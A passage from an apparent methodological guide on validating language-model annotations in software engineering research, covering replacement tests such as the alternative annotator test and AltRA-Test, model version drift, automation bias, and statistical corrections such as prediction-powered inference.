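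Baumann and colleagues publish a confusion matrix for every task, which is especially useful for pushback. Their model, Qwen 3.5 9B, matched the human label on 67% of prompts when it had to choose among three kinds of objection and no objection. When they merged the three kinds into one, it matched 79%, while two people agreed on 94%. The real gap is probably larger, because the model was compared with a consensus label, which is easier to match than one person's label. The study estimates that developers push back in 45.7% of turns. The error in that estimate depends on whether the model falsely detects more objections than it misses.

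### Choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same items

For each task, Baumann and colleagues tried 9 to 11 models with two to four versions of the prompt. They usually kept the combination that did best on 100 human-labeled items, and they report its score on those same items. Such a score is partly luck, because the best combination is likely to be one that happened to suit this sample.

Suppose a researcher tries 30 combinations, each of which would label 70% of the items correctly in the full data. On a sample of 100, a single score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the combinations err independently, the best of the 30 will score about 79% on average. If their scores have a correlation of 0.4, similar to the correlation between the errors of the nine models in Kohli's study, the best will score about 77%. A researcher who relied on that score would expect about 77% accuracy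 on the full data but get 70%.

Real combinations differ in quality, so the scores in *SWE-chat* are probably inflated by less than this. The ranking is still uncertain, because the four models that best labeled the purpose of a prompt scored 76%, 74%, 73% and 72%, a difference of one or two items between each model and the next.

Liu and Gao tested prompts meant to keep false reassurances about a piece of code from misleading models. The best wording raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the functions used to compare wordings, but the gain did not recur on other functions. They then developed further methods on one set of functions, chose the best, and tested it once on 300 new pairs. That method, which checks each note in a separate request, raised accuracy by 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

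A researcher with 100 labelled items could choose the prompt on 50 and score it on the other 50, though the estimate would be less precise with fewer items. The researcher could also split the items into five parts, choose the prompt on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat this until each part has been used once for scoring. The average score estimates how well the whole procedure of trying prompts and keeping the best one works on new items.

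### When people see the model's label first

Correcting a model's labels is faster than labelling from scratch, but the labels may influence the person checking them, an effect psychologists call *automation bias*. Liu and Gao summarise research showing that people tend to accept wrong advice from automated aids, for instance in clinical decisions. Explanations can make people rely on the advice more, which matters because many annotation prompts ask the model to justify its label. People rely on the advice less if they have to decide before seeing it.

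*Reviewing Beyond the Change* used a program to find review comments that mention a file or function outside the proposed change. Language models judged 600 comments to test the program, and people checked some of those judgements on sheets that showed the model's label. For every ten items on the sheets, the study added one or two extra items with deliberately reversed labels.

Four readers caught 46 of the 52 labels that were reversed on purpose and accepted the other 6 (12%). On a second set of sheets, each ordinary item showed either the model's label or its opposite at random, so the reader had to judge every item. That reader caught 14 of 15 planted reversals.

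Across both sets, people agreed with 95% of the models' actual labels. If readers catch 88% of wrong labels and never reject a correct one, the models' real error rate is nearly 6%, not 5%. But the planted reversals were clear cases on which all the models had agreed. The models' own errors are likely to be subtler, and if readers catch only half of them, the real error rate is 10%.

These figures do not separate automation bias from ordinary carelessness, because nobody labelled the same comments without seeing a suggestion. Seeing the same suggestions may also have raised agreement among the four readers, who reached a Fleiss' κ of 0.93.

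Researchers can avoid this problem by having people label the validation sample without seeing the model's labels, and showing them those labels only when they correct the rest of the data. If suggestions are unavoidable, researchers can plant errors in them to check, with little effort, how closely people are reading.

Suggestions can influence models too. In Liu and Gao's experiments, DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of vulnerable functions when the notes were true, but 64% when the notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present. A model shown another annotator's label, or the prefix a developer gave a commit, may be influenced in the same way.

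### The same prompt on another version

A validation result applies to one combination of model version, prompt and settings. Colavito and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released within a few months of each other in 2023. The table shows each version's agreement with the human labels (κ), averaged over ten runs.

| Content of the prompt | March version | June version | June version with room for longer inputs |
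|---|---|---|---|
| Category definitions | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Definitions and one example per category | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Definitions and two examples per category | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The update from the March version to the June version made little difference when the prompt contained only definitions, but with two examples per category it lowered κ from 0.72 to 0.50 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.71. The March version found 81% of feature requests and the June version only 57%. A researcher who validated the two-example prompt in spring and labelled the data in summer would have reported a κ that no longer applied.

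According to the paper's text, κ was above 0.7 in all settings, but its table shows this only for the March version. In the ten settings that used the June versions, including those without definitions in the prompt, κ was between 0.50 and 0.68. It is also unclear how much the examples contributed to the lower scores, because only the prompts without examples included an instruction to reason before answering. OpenAI has since retired all three versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

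Model updates still interrupt studies. Sserunjogi and colleagues labelled their data in ChatGPT with its default settings between November 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT 5.1 labelled 222 conversations and 5.2 labelled the other 43. The researchers compared both versions' labels with the human labels and found no systematic difference. But if the conversations 5.2 labelled were spread evenly through the data, only about 13 of them were among the 80 that people had checked, which is too few to reveal anything but a drastic change.

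In this case, the version number at least showed that something had changed, but Imran and Zaman warn that providers can also change how a model behaves without changing its name. Small changes in prompt wording, such as "defect repair" instead of "bug fix", can also produce different labels. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation, but Liu and Gao point out that a model may still give different answers to the same request. Such choices can even change a study's conclusion.

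Open-weight models solve part of the problem, because researchers can keep a copy that no provider can alter or withdraw. Baumann and colleagues used Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model, to label pushback, although it matched only 67% of the human labels and GPT-5.4 matched 74%. They chose it to reduce cost, since the model has to read the whole preceding conversation for every label. Using an open-weight model also makes the labels easier to reproduce. Imran and Zaman caution that a fixed copy remains sensitive to prompts and settings and may still generate text by random sampling.

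A fixed model can also become less accurate if the data change. *SWE-chat* is still growing, and developers' use of agents is changing quickly. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% in the eight months the study covers. A model that recognises objections well in one kind of session may do worse in another, so a growing data set needs new human labels from time to time.

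### Labels the model may already have seen

Training data for language models commonly includes commits and issues from public projects, so a model may have learned an issue together with the label the project gave it. If researchers use that label as the reference, the model can score well by recalling it and then do worse on a private project or on newer issues. Colavito and colleagues list this as a limitation, since OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

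Their hand-checked labels offer some protection against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the projects' own labels would repeat the mistakes the annotators corrected. But the team published the hand-checked labels in 2023, so later models may have learned them too. Old reference sets are therefore less suitable for testing new models, even if their labels are excellent.

Härtel's test, in which a model received a commit's identifier without its message, can reveal some kinds of memorisation. A more direct test compares the model's accuracy on items created after its training ended with its accuracy on older ones. Memorisation may not explain any difference, since newer projects may also be easier or harder to label.

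Publishing labels makes this problem worse. Sserunjogi and colleagues published each annotator's labels, the disagreements between annotators and the final decisions so that others can check the work, but future models may train on all of it. One compromise is to publish most of the labels and hold back a random portion for testing later models.

### Reporting guidelines and a fixed test set

The 2025 community guidelines for software engineering studies that use language models mostly cover what a paper should disclose. They ask researchers to describe the model's role and report its exact version, settings and date of use. They also ask researchers to publish their prompts and explain how they developed them, validate the model's output with people, and include an open model so that others can repeat at least part of the work.

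Such details show when two studies used different versions, but not whether the difference affected the labels. Imran and Zaman argue that existing guidelines are too general for annotation. Their framework, OLAF, treats a model as a measuring instrument that researchers must test before use and again whenever something changes. They list six properties to report where relevant: agreement between annotators, consensus within a group, the method for combining labels, documentation, the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, and *drift* (changes in the model's behaviour).

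One proposal for detecting drift is to keep a fixed set of 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled. Researchers would run the model on this set again whenever they change its version, prompt or settings. They would then compare the new κ with the old one and check whether the model uses the categories in different proportions.

For the second comparison, Imran and Zaman suggest the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If P and Q are the old and new shares of each category and M is their average, it is

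JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets of labels have no category in common. Values in between are hard to interpret. If a model used to label 30% of commits "fix" and now labels 40% that way, the divergence is only 0.008, even though the change could matter a great deal to a study of bug fixes. The divergence stays at 0 if the model relabels ten fixes as features and ten features as fixes. A table of old labels against new ones shows both kinds of change.

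A set of 100 items can reveal a large loss of accuracy but not a moderate one. Suppose an update corrects four labels and spoils ten. Accuracy falls by six percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time if the update were equally likely to correct a label or spoil it. The loss would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 12 of the 14 changed labels got worse. With 50 items, even larger losses could go undetected. Imran and Zaman have not yet tested whether OLAF makes studies easier to reproduce.

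If the old version is still available, researchers can supplement the fixed set by running both versions on a thousand or more unlabelled items. This step needs no human labelling and shows precisely how many labels change. People can then label a random sample of the items on which the versions differ, without knowing which version gave which label, to find out whether the update made the labels better or worse.

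## Statistical tests of whether a model may replace an annotator

After checking a model against people, researchers still have to decide whether to use its labels in place of a person's. Many accept the model if κ is above a threshold such as 0.6, or if its labels don't differ significantly from people's, but neither rule justifies a replacement. Since 2025, researchers have published three statistical tests for this decision.

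### Thresholds and missing differences

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how well people do on the same task. Nakamura and colleagues split their 14 political science tasks into two groups of seven. In the group with higher human agreement, people's average α with one another was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other group, people reached only 0.28 with one another, and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44 with people. These models would all fail a threshold of 0.6 on the second group, although they did at least as well as a person.

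Accepting a model because it shows "no significant difference" from people is riskier, because a small sample makes a bad model more likely to pass. Suppose annotator A labels 40 commits. A colleague gives the same label as A on 34 of them, and a model does on 28. On ten commits only the colleague matches A, and on four only the model does. A standard test for paired data gives p = 0.18, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from the model matching A 3 percentage points more often than the colleague to 33 points less often, so 40 commits are too few to tell whether the model is as good as the colleague. Ahmed and colleagues used this kind of rule when they looked for items on which GPT-4 could replace a human rating.

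A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the model falls short of people by more than a margin chosen in advance, the largest shortfall researchers will accept. The model passes only if the data rule this out. With a margin of 10 points, the model in the example fails because it could be 33 points worse. A model that does better than people can pass, since only a shortfall counts against it.

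The smaller the margin, the more items a study needs. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and models at deciding whether "they" is singular, plural or generic, sets a margin of two percentage points of accuracy. If a person and a model are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, a study needs about 2,800 items for an 80% chance of passing at that margin, and about 110 at a margin of ten points.

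### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply this idea to each human annotator in turn. For categories, the procedure is as follows:

1. Hold out one annotator.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose the model's label and the share who chose the held-out person's label.
3. Count the items on which the person's share is higher and those on which the model's is higher. The difference between the two counts, divided by the number of items, is d̄.
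4. Test whether d̄ is smaller than a margin ε, which allows for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
6. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Unlike the matched gap, this procedure scores the person and the model against exactly the same people. The test statistic in step 4 is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and s the standard deviation of the item scores (1 if the person is closer to the others, −1 if the model is, 0 for a tie). Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more.

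Suppose that A, B and C label 100 commits "fix" or "not fix", and a model labels them too:

| Human labels | Commits | Model sides with all three or the majority | Model does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| A stands alone | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B stands alone | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C stands alone | 12 | 9 | 3 |

When A is held out, A is closer to B and C than the model is on the 12 commits where the model disagrees with all three annotators. The model is closer on the three commits where A disagrees with B and C but the model agrees with them. All other commits are ties. For instance, when B disagrees with A and C, A matches C and the model matches either B or C, so each matches one annotator.

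| Person held out | Person closer | Model closer | d̄ | p with ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.039 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

Two of these results are individually significant at the 5% level, which would be enough to pass. But running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. With three annotators, the model beats all three if the largest p-value is at most 0.027. Otherwise it beats two if the second smallest is at most 0.018, or one if the smallest is at most 0.009. Here the model beats only C, so it fails.

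With ε = 0.2, all three p-values are below 0.003 and the model beats every annotator. The same labels therefore pass if the researchers call their annotators experts but fail if they call them skilled.

### How much the margin allows

A margin of 0.2 is generous. In the example, the people agree with one another on 85% of commits on average, and the model agrees with them on 79%. With three annotators and two categories, the average d̄ always equals the gap between these two rates, which is just under 7 percentage points here. An ε of 0.2 allows a gap of up to 20 points, minus an allowance for sampling error.

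Calderon and colleagues tried a range of margins with four models on ten data sets. The models almost always failed at margins below 0.05 and almost always passed above 0.3. The margin also mattered in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code review agents, for which three annotators and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified review comments. The model beat none of the annotators at margins (ε) up to 0.2, two at 0.3, and all three at 0.5. *CR-Bench-v2* concludes that replacing people with the model is not justified at low margins. A pass at 0.3 would be weak evidence for replacing them, since so many models pass at that margin. Reporting results for several margins, as *CR-Bench-v2* does, lets readers judge this for themselves.

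Rare categories cause a further problem, because ties count in the model's favour. Suppose three people agree that 6 of 100 commits are fixes and the other 94 are not. A model that ignores the commits' content and always answers "not fix" loses on six commits and ties on the rest, so d̄ is 0.06. With ε = 0.15, it beats all three people.

Calderon and colleagues found this problem in real ratings of news summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, an older model, gave the top score at nearly the same rate and passed the test for consistency, while the other models gave it far less often. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. In the example with six fixes, the weighting raises d̄ from 0.06 to 0.50, so the model that always gives the most common label fails.

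Calderon and colleagues recommend having at least three people label the same items. They set 30 items per person as the minimum for the t-test and found 50 to 100 sufficient in most cases, though a margin of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150 items. A small team can manage this. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) ran the test with three graduate students on sets of 74 and 72 questions.

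### The AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test works poorly when many people each label only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs of texts each. Ten items are far too few to test the model against any one person, so the paper calls the share of annotators the model beats uninformative and does not rely on it.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a version that does not use annotators' identities. It requires at least three human labels per item, but they can come from different people each time:

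1. Draw items at random from the validation sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each item, draw a panel of k human labels.
3. Make a copy of the panel in which the model's label replaces one human label, chosen at random.
4. Calculate α for the human panels (Rₕ) and for the mixed panels (Rₘ).
5. Calculate Rₘ − Rₕ plus the margin.
6. Repeat the procedure several hundred times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

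The margin depends on how much people disagree:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − Rₕ)

Here k_c = 3 is the panel size for which Omar and colleagues calibrated c. With their default of c = 0.1, replacing one of three people may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people reach an α of 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so the mixed panel must reach at least 0.67. A panel of six gets half that margin because one replacement changes α only about half as much.

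In a panel of three, two of the three pairs include the replaced member. If the model uses the categories in about the same proportions as people do, a 10% limit on the rise in the panel's disagreement allows the model to disagree with a person up to 15% more often than two people disagree with each other. If people disagree on 20% of commits, the model may disagree with them on up to 23%, minus an allowance for sampling error.

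In the example with A, B and C, people disagree on 14.7% of commits on average, so the limit is 16.9%. The model disagrees with them on 21.3% and fails the test, whether or not the annotators count as experts. The lazy model also fails. When people agree perfectly, the margin is zero, and α drops as soon as the model misses a fix.

Omar and colleagues calibrated c on simulated annotators with known true labels. With 200 items and four categories, models more accurate than the human annotators passed 98% of the time, and less accurate models passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate models still passed 88% of the time. With only two categories, they passed 82% of the time even with 200 items, so a study that sorts commits into "fix" and "not fix" should plan for a larger sample.

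### Results on real data

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. When the models reasoned step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35%). With the best of up to five prompting techniques for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%).

Whether a model passed depended mostly on the data set. Every model passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating the intensity of loneliness in texts, where people agreed at 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.69. None of the data sets contains commits, issue reports or review comments, so the overall pass rate is a poor predictor of how models would perform on software tasks.

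One data set of images also has reference labels that do not come from the annotators. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

About 100 items were often enough. Models that passed with 300 items first passed with about 115 on average. This average is slightly optimistic because it counts the first size at which a model passed, even if it passed by chance.

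Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. The test's margin grows as people disagree more, and if people agree hardly better than chance, replacing one person's labels with random ones will not lower agreement. In simulations, a model that guessed never passed when human α was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when α was below 0.05.

The two tests sometimes disagree. On nine data sets that suited both, the AltRA-Test and the alternative annotator test, with ε = 0.1, gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. Since 44 models passed the AltRA-Test and 42 passed the alternative annotator test, chance alone would produce agreement in about half of the cases, and κ between the tests is only about 0.44. On a data set about irony, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alternative annotator test. On one about the safety of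 chatbot answers, four passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the alternative annotator test. Researchers should therefore choose the test, like the margin, before they see any results.

### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, the *Statistical Turing Test*. The model replaces each annotator in turn, and agreement (α) has to stay about the same. This is an *equivalence test*, so the model fails if it raises or lowers agreement by more than a set margin. The margin is the difference in α between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a fraction that the researchers choose. The test requires at least four annotators and 80 items.

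GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on judging whether political statements were true (p = 0.155). In both cases, including the model barely changed α. These data are a weak demonstration, since α among people was only 0.20 for the films and 0.10 for the statements. The groups were also large (19 and 43 people), so replacing one person could hardly change the result. Even random labels lowered α only from 0.098 to 0.090 on the political statements.

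The formula wrongly treats every random resample of the items as a new observation, so a researcher can lower the p-value by running more resamples without labelling anything new. On the film ratings, p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose. Also, if the two groups of people happen to agree equally well, the margin is zero and no model can pass.

Equivalence is the right standard when a study is about disagreement itself, such as how much developers differ over what makes code readable. A model that always gave the middle opinion would hide those differences. Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of their test for such cases, but it needs many more items. In simulations with 300 items, models exactly as accurate as people passed only 52% of the time.

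When researchers label commits or issues, they usually want the category that careful people would agree on, so they have no reason to reject a model for being more consistent than human annotators.

### What a pass permits

Passing the AltRA-Test supports replacing one member of a panel on similar items, with the same model and prompt. Software researchers usually want more, because they let a model label thousands of items alone. Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can rely on a model's labels once it passes their test. That is reasonable if one person would otherwise label everything, since their test compares the model with individuals, but it goes too far if three people would otherwise vote on the labels. The model in the worked example passes with ε = 0.2 even though it contradicts all three people on 12 of the 78 commits they agree on.

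None of the tests measures the direction of errors either. If all 12 of those commits are fixes that the model missed, its count of fixes will be too low, but the test result will be the same as if its errors had cancelled out.

Annotators can also all make the same mistake, for instance if they rely on a misleading commit message. A model that makes that mistake too will then agree with them more than a model that reads the code. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who tended towards the same wrong label. Better models always passed the test when they shared this tendency, but 91% passed when only the people had it, so some failed for avoiding the people's mistake. To find such errors, researchers need evidence from outside the panel, such as a maintainer's verdict or the code itself.

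Trying many prompts makes it more likely that at least one will pass, just as it inflates a validation score. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested models on 103 criteria for grading students' answers, with about 56 combinations of model and prompt per criterion. The alternative annotator test was passed by 42% of the combinations, but 87% of the criteria had at least one combination that passed. If 56 unsuitable combinations each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 94% of the time. Real combinations make similar errors, which lowers that figure, but the risk of a lucky pass is still considerable.

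The same problem affects the 95 passes that Omar and colleagues report for the best prompts. Their proof that unsuitable models rarely pass assumes that researchers choose the model and prompt independently of the test sample. The best single technique, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 83 cases. Some of the other 12 may have passed because the prompt suits that particular model, and some probably passed by luck. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on other items and running the test once.

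### Studies with two coders

Many software studies have too few annotators to run these tests as recommended. The AltRA-Test needs at least three labels per item, and the Statistical Turing Test needs at least four annotators. Rahman, Saghi, Sserunjogi, Fatima and their colleagues all had two people label the items they used to check a model. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), two authors labelled 100 review comments to check Llama 3.1 70B before it labelled the rest. In *HalluJudge* (2026), two annotators labelled 143 for the same purpose.

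The alternative annotator test can be run with two people, but Calderon and colleagues consider it less reliable in that case. Holding out one person leaves only one other for comparison, so that person's labeling habits become the standard.

The test's result can be estimated roughly for the 100 commits that two people labelled in the study by Rahman and colleagues. The two people agreed on 76 commits, and a typical model differed from both on about 11 of these. The published κ values imply that, on the other 24, the model matched the second rater about 14 times and the first author about 8 times. These counts give a d̄ of −0.03 with the first author held out and 0.03 with the second rater held out. With ε = 0.15, the model beats both people. With ε = 0.1, it beats only the first author, but it still passes because it needs to beat only half of the annotators. The keyword rules lose to both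 people at either value of ε.

For teams with one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that treats the expert's labels as the standard and tests whether the model matches them as well as less experienced annotators do. This would suit a project in which a maintainer labels a sample and students would otherwise label the rest. The result depends on the students, since a model can easily outperform careless ones.

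The simplest solution is usually to add a third person. At two minutes per commit, labelling 100 commits takes about three and a half hours. All three people must label independently, so someone who only settles disagreements between the other two does not count.

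## How labelling errors change research results, and how to correct them

A model can pass a replacement test and still lead researchers to a false finding. The tests measure how often the model's labels differ from people's. Most studies then use the labels to compare groups, for instance the share of bug fixes among agents' and people's commits. The result of that comparison also depends on which commits the model gets wrong.

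### How error rates create a difference

Suppose that 25% of the commits in each of two groups of projects are fixes. In group A, a model finds 90% of the fixes (its *sensitivity*, another name for recall) and correctly labels 90% of the other commits "not fix" (its *specificity*). In group B, where developers write shorter messages, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%. The share of fixes that the model reports is

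measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The labelled rate is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 30% in group A and 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 23.75% in group B. These rates differ by more than six percentage points, although the true rate is the same in both groups.

The researcher could not detect this from agreement figures, because the model's κ with an error-free human annotator would be nearly the same in both groups, at 0.75 in group A and 0.76 in group B. Labelling more commits makes the researcher more certain of a difference that does not exist. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.4 to 10.1 points with 1,000 commits per group, and from 5.0 to 7.5 with 10,000.

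The same error rates can also hide or reverse a real difference between the groups. If a third of the commits in group B were fixes, the model would label 30% of the commits in each group as fixes. If 30% of the commits in group B were fixes, the model would label 27.5% of that group's commits as fixes, and group A would seem to have a larger share of fixes although its true share is smaller.

Error rates that are equal across the groups being compared distort results less. They multiply every true difference by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so with both at 90%, a difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. A researcher may then overlook a small difference, but the errors will not create a false difference or reverse a real one.

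Error rates often differ between groups because the groups write differently. This is probably why keyword rules produced a difference between Devin's code and human code that better labels did not show. Language models can also react to details unrelated to the category. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports that cues about prestige shifted annotations by 12 to 13 points. An agent's name in a commit message might have a similar effect, and it would affect only one of the groups.

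Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, describe a real case in which model labels reversed a result. They had GPT-4o, now an old model, label texts for politeness, political bias and attitudes to global warming. Its agreement with people was highest on global warming, with a κ of 0.57. They tested whether headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" more often treat global warming as a serious concern. These headlines did so less often according to the human labels, but more often according to GPT-4o's.

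### False, missed and reversed findings

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks, none involving software, from 21 social science data sets. One task was to sort sentences from British party manifestos into economically left-wing and right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

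The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The researchers ran every comparison with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and checked whether the results matched in statistical significance and direction.

| Labels from | False findings | Missed findings | Reversed findings |
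|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% |

A false finding is a significant difference that appears in the model's labels but not in the human labels. The other two columns cover comparisons where the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels show either none or one in the opposite direction.

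Random labels led to far fewer false findings than the models did, because random errors are unrelated to the groups being compared. A model's errors depend on the wording of a text, which often differs between groups. The table probably overstates somewhat how often the models led to false findings, because Baumann and colleagues treat a difference as absent whenever it is not significant in the human labels. A difference with p = 0.06 in the human labels and p = 0.04 in the model's labels counts as a false finding, although it may be real.

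In the study, the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. This figure is the average of the rate of false findings and the combined rate of missed and reversed findings, so it applies when half of the hypotheses a researcher tests are true. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave the right direction for a difference, its estimated size was off by 41% on average.

Researchers can also get the result they want by trying several models and prompts. For 94% of the comparisons with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the comparisons with a difference in the human labels, at least one combination reversed it. Each task had at least 90 combinations, so some false findings would have occurred by chance. That is a good reason to choose the model and prompt before looking at the results, or to report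 the results of every combination.

The overall error rate fell with model size, from 50% with Llama's 1-billion-parameter model to 37% with 8 billion parameters and 32% with 70 billion. Findings near the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70% around p = 0.05. Once accuracy was taken into account, the prompt's level of detail and the inclusion of examples made little difference. High accuracy did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, conclusions were wrong in half of the cases despite an F1 of 0.93. Models that passed the alternative annotator test could also lead to wrong conclusions.

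Baumann and colleagues found no link between these errors and human agreement, but they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. This left most tasks with an α of 1, so they could hardly have detected a link.

Labels from newer models still need correction. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, estimated how the share of hateful comments differs between online platforms. With labels from Claude Sonnet 5, the estimates were typically off by 5.5 percentage points, slightly more than with 300 human labels and no model (5.2 points). With labels from Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, they were typically off by 3.3 points. A researcher could not have predicted this from the models' general ability.

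### Inverting the confusion matrix

The oldest correction solves the formula for the measured share for the true one:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model labels 30% of commits as fixes, and a validation sample shows a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The true share is then (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75, or 26.7%. With more than two categories, researchers invert the confusion matrix, as Rahman and colleagues did for four kinds of maintenance.

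A comparison between groups needs separate error rates for each group. In the example with groups A and B, correcting with separate rates gives the correct share of 25% for both. Averaging the rates gives a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.925. Correcting with these averages gives shares of 29.0% and 21.0%, which increases the false difference from 6 points to 8.

The correction also magnifies mistakes in the estimated error rates, because it divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For a weak model with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.7, the divisor is 0.3, which more than triples any mistake in the numerator.

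The correction can work even if the validation sample contains a different share of fixes from the full data, for example because it comes from an older release. But the model must have the same sensitivity and specificity on both, which researchers often cannot check.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a correction that makes no assumption about the model's errors. Researchers take the model's average over the unlabelled items and add the average difference between human and model labels in a random validation sample:

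θ = (1/N) × Σ f(unlabelled items) + (1/n) × Σ (Y − f)

Here Y is the human label and f the model's label, with 1 for "fix" and 0 for "not fix". N is the number of items that only the model labelled, and n is the number that people labelled too. The 95% confidence interval is

θ ± 1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance. An interval based on human labels alone would have σ²(Y)/n under the root. If N is large, the corrected interval is narrower whenever the difference between the model's label and the person's varies less than the person's labels do.

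Suppose the model labels 30% of 10,000 commits as fixes, and people label another 300. They find 80 fixes, of which the model missed 12, and the model also raised 22 false alarms. On average the model's share is (22 − 12) / 300 = 3.3 points too high, so the corrected share is 26.7%. The human labels alone and the inverted confusion matrix also give 26.7%, because the model happens to label 30% of the sample as fixes too. But the methods differ in precision:

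| Method | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 21.7% to 31.7% | 300 |
| Inverted confusion matrix | 21.7% to 31.6% | 310 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 22.8% to 30.6% | 495 |
| The same with a tuned weight | 23.2% to 30.2% | 610 |

The last row uses a later refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives the best weight as

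λ = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f)

limited to values between 0 and 1. The numerator measures how closely the two sets of labels vary together. In the example λ is 0.70. If a model's labels are unrelated to people's, λ is close to 0 and the method relies on the human labels alone.

In the *Science* version of the paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data from several sciences. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images with the correction and 449 without it. For a question about gene activity in yeast, the reduction was much smaller, from 900 measurements to 764.

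Researchers would correct groups A and B separately. The model's share is 5 points too high in group A and 1.25 points too low in group B, so both corrected estimates would be 25%, apart from sampling error.

### Regression with known sampling probabilities

Many studies use a regression to account for several factors at once, such as a project's size, its programming language and whether an agent wrote the code. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

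Their remedy, *design-based supervised learning*, corrects the labels before running the regression:

1. Give every item a known probability π of selection for human labelling. It may differ between items but must never be zero.
2. Draw the sample and have people label it.
3. Train a simple statistical model on those labels to predict the human label from the language model's label and other known facts about the item. Call the prediction g.
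4. Replace each item's label with the corrected value Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g), where R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise.
5. Run the regression on the corrected values.

Researchers split the data into parts and, for each part, train g on the other parts, so that an item's own label does not affect its prediction.

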